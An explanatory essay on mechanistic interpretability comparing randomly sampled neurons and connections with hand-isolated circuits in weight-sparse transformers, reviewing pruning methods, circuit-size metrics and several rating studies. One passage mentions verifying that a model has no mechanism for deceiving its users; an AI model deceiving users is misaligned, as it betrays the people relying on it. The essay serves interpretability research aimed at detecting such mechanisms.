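# Measuring how interpretable neurons and connections are: randomly chosen components compared with isolated circuits

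## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers decide how the network adjusts its internal numbers during training, but they do not decide what those numbers compute, and afterwards they mostly do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

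Researchers can now explain some small parts of small models very well. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), Leo Gao, who led an OpenAI project on training models that are easier to take apart, warned that neurons or connections picked at random from the same models are "generally not nearly as interpretable" as those in the specific circuits his team had isolated. He proposed that researchers design good interpretability metrics and then "hillclimb" them, which means repeatedly changing the models and methods and keeping whatever raises the score. He thought this could lead to "an interpretable GPT-1" (GPT-1, from 2018, is the first of OpenAI's GPT models and tiny by present standards).

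Gao gives no measurement for the claim about random components and describes no sample or scoring. In the comments, he adds that the post is his personal opinion and may not represent his team's. He is still well placed to know, since he published the post within a month of the research it refers to, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*.

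*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind that announcement, makes a milder claim. According to a footnote, randomly selected nodes (the paper's word for neurons and channels) "seem to be somewhat interpretable". The evidence is a screenshot of code snippets on which a few randomly chosen channels had especially high or low values. Readers can judge whether the snippets for each channel have anything in common. The team removed dead nodes before drawing the sample. Nobody scored the channels, and the screenshot includes no connections.

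The footnote and the post can both be true, because "somewhat interpretable" describes random nodes on their own, while "not nearly as interpretable" compares them with a hand-picked group. Still, a reader who saw only the footnote would be more hopeful than one who saw only the post, and neither includes a number that could show how much hope is justified.

### One circuit, part by part

The simplest circuit in the paper predicts the quotation mark that closes a Python string. Python strings can use single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. A model that predicts Python therefore has to keep track of the type of the opening mark until the end of the string.

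The model reads text as tokens, short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary (2,048 of them here). After each token, it outputs a probability for every possible next one. Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream and describe it as a way for layers to communicate. It holds the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far. Each position in the list is called a channel. Two kinds of layer take turns reading from the stream and adding their results to it.

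MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons. For each token, a neuron multiplies the channels it reads by its weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve to produce one number, its activation. Further weights write multiples of that number back into the stream. A connection is a single nonzero weight of this sort, linking two components. A component is any single part that a researcher can examine alone: a neuron, a channel or a connection.

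Neurons work on one token at a time, while attention heads move information from one token to another. At each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The larger the product of the current token's query and an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies into the current token's stream.

The quotation circuit uses these parts in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either type, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the earlier token with a high key, which is the opening mark, and copies its type. The sign of the copied number shifts the prediction towards the matching mark.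 Gao and colleagues draw the whole circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The usual evidence that an explanation describes what the model does comes from disrupting parts of the model and measuring the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gives the right quotation mark a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69. At 86 per cent the loss is 0.15, the level that the team usually required of a circuit, and at 100 per cent it is zero.

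To ablate a component is to replace its value with something uninformative and run the model again. Zero ablation puts in a zero, mean ablation the component's average value. The resulting change in loss is the component's impact. The choice of replacement can matter a good deal, as one check on the quotation circuit shows. When the team set the query to zero, the loss over general training text rose by 0.000147 per token; when they fixed it at a constant, the loss rose by only 0.000026, less than a fifth as much. So the query has to be switched on, but hardly needs to vary. (Both figures are minute, which is unsurprising: most tokens in a Python file do not close a string.)

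A circuit is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, and they test the claim by ablation. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour breaks when they ablate only the circuit. Faithfulness is the general term for how well a circuit or an explanation matches what the original model computes.

### Why a neuron can be hard to read

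Few neurons in an ordinary model are as easy to interpret as the two above. Many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe how this discovery undermined an early hope, taken from neuroscience, that single neurons would be the natural unit of study. They add that attention heads are no better as a unit of study.

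The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, suppose a model has two channels to represent three concepts, "inside a string", "inside a list" and "inside a comment". It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, it multiplies the two channel values by the two numbers of that concept's direction and adds the products. When only "inside a string" is on, the check for it returns 1 and the other two return −0.5, so a later neuron that ignores negative totals gets all three answers right. When "list" and "comment" are on together, the channels hold (−1, 0), and the checks for those two concepts each return 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts seldom occur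 together. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), models seem to exploit this, since most concepts are absent from most inputs. However, anyone who inspects only the first channel will see it change for strings, lists and comments.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but these neurons could also have other causes. Gao and colleagues call superposition only "one hypothesized cause" of the problem.

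Channels in an ordinary model are also an arbitrary unit to study. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Channel 17 is therefore no better a place to look for a concept than some mixture of channels 17, 40 and 212. If a random channel is unreadable, the reason may be a poor choice of unit more than a muddled model.

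One response is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates the activations *x* as *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed direction and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. In the example above, a successful SAE would recover the three directions and give each its own dictionary entry.

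Gao's team changed the model itself by training weight-sparse models, in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest of them, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. (A dense model has no such constraint.) Gao's separate note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, explains that activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, while weight sparsity limits which parts can influence which. A neuron that can reach only a few channels has little room to spread a concept across many. Rotating the residual stream would also generally make the zero weights nonzero, so it is at least sensible to ask about a single channel or neuron in such a model. The gap that Gao reports is more telling because he found it in models built to have readable parts.

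Neurons in dense models can still be useful for interpretability. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE features do, and they use neurons directly to trace circuits. But this finding, too, is about circuits, and a behaviour can depend on a small number of neurons while most of the others are hard to interpret.

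### Explaining a behaviour and explaining a model

Even if the account of the quotation circuit is right in every detail, it explains only what the model does when a string needs closing. It does not even fully describe the circuit's own parts. The two neurons and two attention channels at its core have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also checked whether nodes in the circuit keep the same meaning across the model's whole training text, and found that some do and some do not. The example they print, which they label as cherry-picked, is a node that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

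Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that a circuit shows what a set of weights does for one task on one kind of text, but the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Methods that start from a behaviour work when the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for. They do not give a full account of what the model contains, and some weights belong to no named circuit.

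For some purposes this hardly matters. A person who wants to know how the model closes quotations can explain only the components that do so, provided the ablations give the expected results. But it matters a great deal for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, because these cover every part of the model, including the parts nobody selected. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard for understanding, which is that knowledge of the mechanisms should let a person predict the network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or achieve some other practical goal. OpenAI concedes that "large parts" of what its sparse models compute remain uninterpreted.

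A commenter under Gao's post doubts that anyone can meet the strict version of this standard. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and that a large model inherits too much of the world's detail for anyone to show this. Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether one could cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no explanation of the whole. These are fair worries about the final goal, but the unselected components still matter just as much, because even a collection of regional explanations needs some way to measure how much of the model it covers.

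Random sampling is the obvious way to estimate what share of a model's neurons can be explained. If a researcher draws 100 neurons at random and finds good explanations for 15, then about 15 per cent of the model's neurons have one, give or take seven percentage points. Well-understood circuits can't support such an estimate, however many there are, because researchers chose them for the behaviours they serve. The researchers had also written down those behaviours beforehand, which gave them a head start in explaining the components. Someone who already knows that a neuron helps to close strings has a hypothesis to start from, which they wouldn't have for a neuron drawn at random.

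The size of the gap therefore depends on which components are sampled. Results may differ between neurons and connections, and between sparse and dense models. It also matters whether the sample includes components that do nothing. Gao and colleagues' training method prevented neurons from losing nearly all their connections. They suspect that this kept some irrelevant neurons alive and made random nodes look less monosemantic. If so, some of the nodes they sampled may have had no function to find, which is a different problem from a working node that is hard to explain. Telling the two apart requires measuring a node's impact as well as judging its meaning.

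Knowing the size of the gap would not settle what could guide work on closing it. The paper's main metric is the number of connections in the pruned circuits, averaged over 20 hand-written tasks. It does not measure components outside those circuits, so a team could improve on it for years while the rest of the model stayed just as hard to understand. Gao and colleagues accept that it also misses part of what people mean by interpretability. A metric for the whole model would have to cover the components outside the circuits. It would also have to stay reliable when teams optimize for it, since they will keep any change that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

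## How interpretable circuits were isolated in weight-sparse models

To isolate circuits, Gao and colleagues trained models with very few connections, then searched each model for the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task. Choices at both stages affect how readable the surviving parts look, so a fair comparison with randomly drawn parts has to account for those choices.

### Training with most weights at zero

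The models are small and follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code generated by two other OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Of this code, 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The team hoped that the simple code would let interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but did not test whether it does.

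Training a weight-sparse model adds one step to the usual routine. After each update, the program keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still calculates an update for it, and a big enough update puts it among the largest. The fraction kept falls steadily from 100 per cent to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

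The team also limits how many activations can be nonzero, though much less severely than weights. At several points in each layer, the model keeps the quarter of the values that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Limiting activations somewhat helped, but a much tighter limit worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

One part of the model is dense. It is a 2,048 by 2,048 table of numbers that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. The table records which tokens tend to follow which, so it can be understood without a circuit, and the sparse layers don't have to memorize these pairs.

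A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and the team does not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, but he accepts it because it makes the circuits clean.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

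The team wrote 20 small tasks in Python, each with two possible continuations. The prompts come in pairs that differ in the detail that determines the answer. In one task, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. In another, it has to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True".

The team then prunes the model to find the parts that each task needs. They attach a switch to every node, counting as a node each neuron, each attention channel, and each place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has three nodes and two connections. Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over the whole training text (mean ablation). Each switch has the same setting for every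 prompt and token.

Nobody could try all the combinations of thousands of switches, so the team uses gradient descent to find a good one. Each switch depends on an adjustable number, τ, and is on when τ is above zero. The algorithm adjusts all the τs to minimize

task loss + *λk*,

where *k* is the number of nodes switched on and *λ* is the price of keeping one. Gradient descent needs to know how this sum would change if a τ moved slightly, and for an on–off switch the answer is almost always "not at all". The algorithm therefore calculates slopes as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. When it finishes, a further search adjusts *k* until the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15.

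For each combination of model and task, the team ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings, and it reports that the first attempts were generally poor. It also rescaled and shifted each pruned model's outputs to suit the task, and concedes that it is unclear whether this is principled. A long search is reasonable if the aim is to find the smallest sufficient circuit, but it also has more chances to find a set of nodes that reaches the target through a mechanism the full model doesn't use. A later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives four lines of evidence that the pruning algorithm produces unfaithful circuits.

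The choice of mean ablation makes cheating of this sort harder than it might have been. In early experiments, the team tried activation patching, which replaces a node's value with its value on the other prompt in the pair. Scores were much easier to achieve, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In the task with sets and strings, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact wherever the model has stored it. A circuit can then pass the test even if it leaves out the parts that copy the name, which the model needs. Freezing those parts at an average over all text removes the name, and the circuit fails unless it includes them. (Mean ablation is still weaker than causal scrubbing, a stricter test that the circuits do not fully pass.)

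### What the connection count measures

Gao and colleagues score a model by counting the connections between the surviving nodes in each circuit and taking the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which is the twentieth root of the product of the 20 counts. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

The geometric mean stops a single huge circuit from dominating the score. It also means that halving a circuit of 10 connections improves the score as much as halving one of 1,000. A team could therefore improve its score by shrinking circuits that are already small enough to draw on a whiteboard, while leaving the large ones unreadable.

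The team compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on their training text. At any given target loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The team also ran the test in reverse, and ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. So the circuits are both sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least as measured by mean ablation.

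Part of the 16-fold difference probably comes from how connections are counted. Almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so if ten channels and the ten neurons that read them all survive pruning, the circuit has 100 connections, however few of them do anything useful. The same nodes in a sparse model might have 15. The algorithm can switch off nodes but not single connections, so it cannot remove a useless connection between two useful nodes. The team agrees that pruning connections directly would be ideal. Doing so would presumably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, but we can't tell by how much from the 16-fold figure.

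The comparison among sparse models is less exposed to this problem. When the team made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the training loss fell and the circuits got smaller. A wider model spreads the same number of weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. When the team instead removed weights from a model of fixed width, the circuits shrank but the loss rose, so extra sparsity alone trades ability for simpler circuits. The team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

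### Three circuits, read by hand

Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. To see whether people could understand the circuits, they picked three tasks across two models and spent about a working day on each circuit. They removed leftover nodes by hand and tested their descriptions of each circuit by changing activations.

The circuit that closes strings is the cleanest. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, and according to Gao and colleagues' blog post, one residual channel encodes a single mark and another a double mark. The circuit's two MLP neurons read these channels and write signals into others. The attention head then has to distinguish the opening mark from the tokens after it. It multiplies its query by each token's key, raises *e* to the power of each product, and divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.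 In an invented example, the query is 1, the opening mark's key is 5 and the keys of four other tokens are 0, so the opening mark gets *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 4), or 97 per cent, of the attention. If its value is +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about +1.95 or −1.95. The complete circuit has five residual channels, two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values.

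The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. An opening bracket switches on three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 sums them into a value that marks each opening bracket. This head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of their values, which roughly measures nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this measure as its query and responds only when the measure passes a threshold. Its output makes the model predict two brackets.

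An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. So if this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Both the full model and the pruned circuit do this. The team could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Long nested lists even caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than any of the ablations, because the team used its explanation to predict mistakes on inputs it had not used to find the circuit.

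However, the description is simpler than the circuit that pruning found. In that circuit, a head in layer 3 also counted brackets, and an MLP in the last layer also contributed to the output. The team removed both and scaled up what was left. To check that the layer 3 contribution was redundant, the team replaced it with a multiple of the one from layer 2. Loss on the training text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when the team set the contribution to zero, so most of it was redundant, but not all. The team warns that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

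The third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, a head in layer 4 copies its name into the token that shows its type. When the variable comes up later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. The team inferred this algorithm by inspecting the circuit and says only that it believes the model works this way.

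For each circuit, the team also counted how many connections its main parts have to the rest of the network:

| | Closing strings | Nesting depth | Variable type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 6 channels | 7 attention channels |
| Their connections to the rest of the network | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description | 100 |
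| How sure the team is of its account | confident | reasonably confident | believes it |
| Could someone trace it without task data? | optimistic | likely difficult | may be difficult |

The last row matters for random components because they come without a task. The three circuits were the ones that looked simplest to begin with, yet the team is optimistic about tracing only one of them without task data. The number of connections per part doesn't fully explain the difference. It is about 10 for closing strings, 47 for nesting depth and 14 for variable type. The variable-type circuit has nearly as few connections per part as the string circuit, but the team doubts that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

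### Comparison with a circuit from 2022

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao shows how far the field has come by using an earlier circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). That paper studied how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model can get the correct answer, "Mary", by finding all the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains. The circuit that does this has 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

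Each of those heads has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,600 attention channels. Gao says the main parts of his team's circuits consist of about half a dozen channels and neurons, for behaviours he considers roughly as complex. The 2022 circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is ablated.

Wang and colleagues also used an easier test. They replaced the outputs of ablated heads with averages over sentences from the same templates, but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who did what, but keeps anything all such sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Gao's team used averages over all its training text, so the circuit has to supply that shared information itself.

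The results were mixed even on the easier test. In the full model, the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of this, retaining 87 per cent of the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, in which case removing any group of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit as to the full model. This held for random groups and for whole categories of heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found groups for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, almost as much as the full model's average margin.

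Spare capacity was one cause of trouble. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. A randomly sampled head could therefore look unimportant and hard to explain in normal conditions if it does its most recognizable work only when other heads fail, and ablating it alone would not correct that impression.

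The comparison between the two circuits is loose, as Gao accepts in a footnote, because Wang and colleagues took apart an existing dense model, whereas his team built new models to be interpretable. He guesses that his team's methods can be extended to existing models, but the evidence so far is preliminary. The team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. It then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar experiment with "while True" and "return True" worked less well. The team had picked both channels by hand because they were important and seemed to have clear meanings. The 16-fold comparison has faults, but it is stronger evidence that sparsity helps because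 it uses the same tasks and pruning method for both kinds of model.

### Why parts of a circuit look better than average

The parts of these circuits went through several filters, each of which makes them look more interpretable than the rest of the model.

Pruning is the most obvious filter. It keeps components that matter to the task and discards those it can freeze without much harm. Each remaining component therefore has a noticeable effect on a known behaviour, which a random component may not have.

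The tasks also hide polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron responds to double quotation marks, tab characters and the word "queue". Only the quotation mark changes within each pair of prompts in the string task, so this neuron would seem to detect only quotation marks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits, especially for the harder tasks, contain nodes that also have other functions.

The team then chose the three tasks out of 20 "for their apparent simplicity" and spent about a day on each. Researchers studying several hundred random neurons can't examine each one that closely. Some neurons that seem meaningless after a few minutes might make sense after a few hours, particularly to someone who had traced their connections, but it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who used a language model to write and test descriptions, could reliably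 explain about 15 per cent of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from one of the team's models.

A training rule required at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel, which may have kept some irrelevant neurons alive. A random sample would include these neurons, while pruning would normally leave them out of a circuit. The rule made the loss worse and had an unclear effect on interpretability, and the team isn't sure they would use the rule again.

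The samples at the end of the paper's appendix are not enough to tell which influence is stronger. The four random nodes are all residual channels, taken at the point where an early layer reads them, and none is a neuron. For each node, the team printed three snippets of code from near the 5th percentile of its activations and three from near the 95th. Two of the nodes have an activation of exactly zero at one of these points, so half of their snippets only show code on which the node is inactive. For the hand-picked node, from the string circuit, the team printed examples from across the whole range, including the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. Its meaning would probably be clearer even if the nodes were sampled in the same way, but the difference in sampling makes the comparison unfair.

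Gao and colleagues released their models, so people can now draw a larger sample themselves. On the website Neuronpedia, visitors can browse the neurons in one layer of one of these models and click a button to see a random neuron. The site has no count of how many of these neurons make sense.

### Where the team's own measures disagree

The connection count doesn't measure whether individual nodes are simple, so Gao and colleagues used a second test, called binarization. They forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, depending on whether its activation was above or below a threshold, and measured how much the task loss rose. If a node still works with only two values, an explanation has to cover when it is on but not how strongly.

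The results were noisy, but with width held constant, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but nodes that were generally harder to binarize. A plausible reason is that a model with fewer connections has to send more information through each of them. The bracket circuit, for example, uses the strength of a single signal to represent depth. Neither circuit size nor ease of binarization is obviously the right measure here. As the team points out, a node with three levels, for "outside a list", "in a list" and "in a list within a list", fails the binarization test but is easy to understand.

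A third measure, kurtosis, agrees with the connection count. The team found that sparser weights gave the residual stream higher kurtosis, which means that its values are mostly near zero with occasional large exceptions. The team regards this as a sign of better features, because rarely active features tend to be easier to interpret. A researcher trying to improve the features would therefore remove more weights if they measured kurtosis, but put some back if they measured binarization.

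Training on more tokens improved the models' loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. Minimizing the connection count alone would favor stopping training early and accepting a worse model. The team therefore always plots circuit size against loss and counts a change as progress only if it improves the trade-off between the two.

The team found a bug that made some of the weights, including the token encodings, go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, when they should have changed gradually. Fixing the bug made both the loss and the interpretability score very slightly worse, so the team left it in. Keeping a bug because it improves the scores is a small case of hill-climbing, but it was probably harmless here, because two separate measures agreed and the effect was tiny. The team doesn't explain why the bug helps.

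## Ratings of neurons drawn at random

Gao and colleagues did not score random neurons in their weight-sparse models, but several teams have scored them in dense models since 2022. These teams drew the neurons before looking for a meaning in them, so their results do not depend on which behaviour someone chose to study. The scores are still difficult to compare between studies because they vary with the texts the judge sees and how hard the judge tries.

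### One or two minutes per neuron

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic rated 660 neurons to test whether a new design for MLP layers made neurons easier to interpret. They trained an ordinary model and a redesigned one at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They drew 60 random neurons from each of these ten models and 60 from an extra 16-layer model.

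Three members of the team judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages containing tokens that activated it strongly, and had a minute or two to find a pattern. They passed the neuron if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

About 35 per cent of neurons in the ordinary models passed, and the share was still 33 per cent in the largest one. A sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but pooling all 300 neurons from the ordinary models cuts this to about five.

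The choice of rater mattered more than that. One rater passed only about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40 per cent. When the three compared notes afterwards, the strict rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

A rater working quickly may miss a pattern that would emerge after an hour, or accept one that is wrong. The second mistake was easy to make here because the raters saw plenty of text on which the neuron was active, but very little that fit the supposed pattern and left the neuron inactive. A neuron that responded to "apple" and "pear" but not to "plum" would probably have passed as a fruit neuron.

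Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the method. In a note added after publication, they explain that a neuron's top examples show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped that its strong activations would be a good guide to the rest of its range, but later experiments made them doubt this, especially when models are trained to make the strong activations look clean.

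### Features that the new design may have hidden

In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input total. The softmax linear unit that Elhage and colleagues designed makes the neurons in a layer compete. It turns each total *x*ᵢ into

*x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + …).

In a layer of four neurons, a concept with its own neuron might give totals of (4, 0, 0, 0). The unit then outputs about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), keeping most of the signal. If the model spreads a concept over two neurons, with totals of (1, 1, 0, 0), the output is about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which loses nearly two-thirds of the signal. This should push the model towards giving each concept its own neuron.

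On its own, the change made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Normalizing the two outputs above gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1). This raises the activation of the neurons for the spread-out concept from a tenth of that of the neuron for the concentrated concept to more than half.

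The raters saw the values before normalization. About 60 per cent of neurons passed in the redesigned models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35 per cent in the ordinary models. The extra 16-layer model, which had the normalization but not the new unit, was about halfway between. At 64 layers, 42 per cent of neurons passed in the redesigned model and 33 per cent in the ordinary one. With 60 neurons from each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

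But the rest of the model receives the values after normalization, so a concept that looked faint to the raters could still affect predictions. To investigate, one team member took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand texts by whether they fitted that description. Among texts that activated the neuron weakly, unrelated ones were much more common after normalization than before it. He worked informally and without blinding, but the team found the effect striking enough to believe it is real.

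Elhage and colleagues suspect that the redesign makes some concepts easier to find and others harder. They still considered it an improvement because they could now understand many neurons that they could not understand before, particularly in the first layer. However, a 25-point rise in the share of neurons that pass could come with a smaller improvement in understanding the model, or none.

### Looking at weak activations too

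In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the weakness in the earlier ratings. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. For each neuron or feature, they divided the range from zero to its highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from every interval. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and weakly to five others could therefore no longer be rated interpretable based on the first concept alone.

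One team member, blinded, scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. His rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. He considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it.

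A median of zero is compatible with a pass rate of 35 per cent. If about a third of neurons have a plausible explanation, the median neuron has none. The studies also used different models and raters, so comparing them does not show how much the weak activations lowered the scores.

The sampling slightly favoured features. Bricken and colleagues first excluded 168 features that were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 that were active less than once in a million and had other odd properties. Together these made up 11 per cent of the dictionary. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of what working features mean, but the results then describe the typical feature only among the other 89 per cent.

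They also found that neurons could stay hard to interpret in a model without superposition. In some experiments, they allowed only one neuron in the layer to be active at a time, so the model could not spread a concept over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The training text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that situation and gives three tokens equal probability in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though A and B have nothing in common.

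This argument may help explain why randomly chosen parts of Gao's models are hard to interpret. His team limited weights severely and activations less strictly, but neither limit removes the incentive to use one neuron for several things when there are too few neurons to represent each one separately.

### Circuit members against random draws

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate both circuit members and components drawn at random from the same model, Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. This makes their study the most direct test of Gao's claim.

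They used circuits for two tasks. In the first, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with a subject on the far side of a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" and not "do". In the second, a classifier built on the model's activations predicts a person's profession from a short biography. (The dataset for this task is called Bias in Bios.)

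To find the agreement circuit, the team estimated how activation patching each component would affect the model's output. For example, they estimated how far the model's preference would move from "is" towards "are" if it read "The teacher" but one component took the value it has for "The teachers". Because there are so many components, they calculated these estimates from gradients instead of testing each one. For the biographies, which don't come in pairs, they estimated the effect of setting each component to zero.

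The raters received the 30 components with the largest estimated effects in each task, along with components drawn uniformly at random. They saw texts that activated the component, with the active tokens shaded, and a list of the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the team ablated it. They then wrote a description and rated the component's interpretability from 0 to 100. The mean ratings were as follows:

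| | Random draws | Agreement circuit (top 30) | Biography circuit (top 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

SAE features show a gap in the direction Gao describes, of 9.5 points in one task and 28.7 in the other. Neurons show hardly any gap, with those that mattered most for agreement scoring slightly lower than random ones and those that mattered most for the biographies scoring slightly higher.

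Marks and colleagues do not report how many random components they included, how many people rated them, whether the raters knew the source of each component, or how widely the ratings varied. We can therefore only guess the size of the chance error. If ratings of individual components had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 30 components would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. The differences for neurons would then be well within the range expected by chance, the 9.5-point difference would suggest a real effect, and the 28.7-point difference would be very hard to attribute to chance.

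The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. The team noticed that the raters tended to describe components by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This may be one reason the biography features scored so much better than the agreement features. Someone looking for a topic can name a feature for nursing more easily than one for the end of a relative clause.

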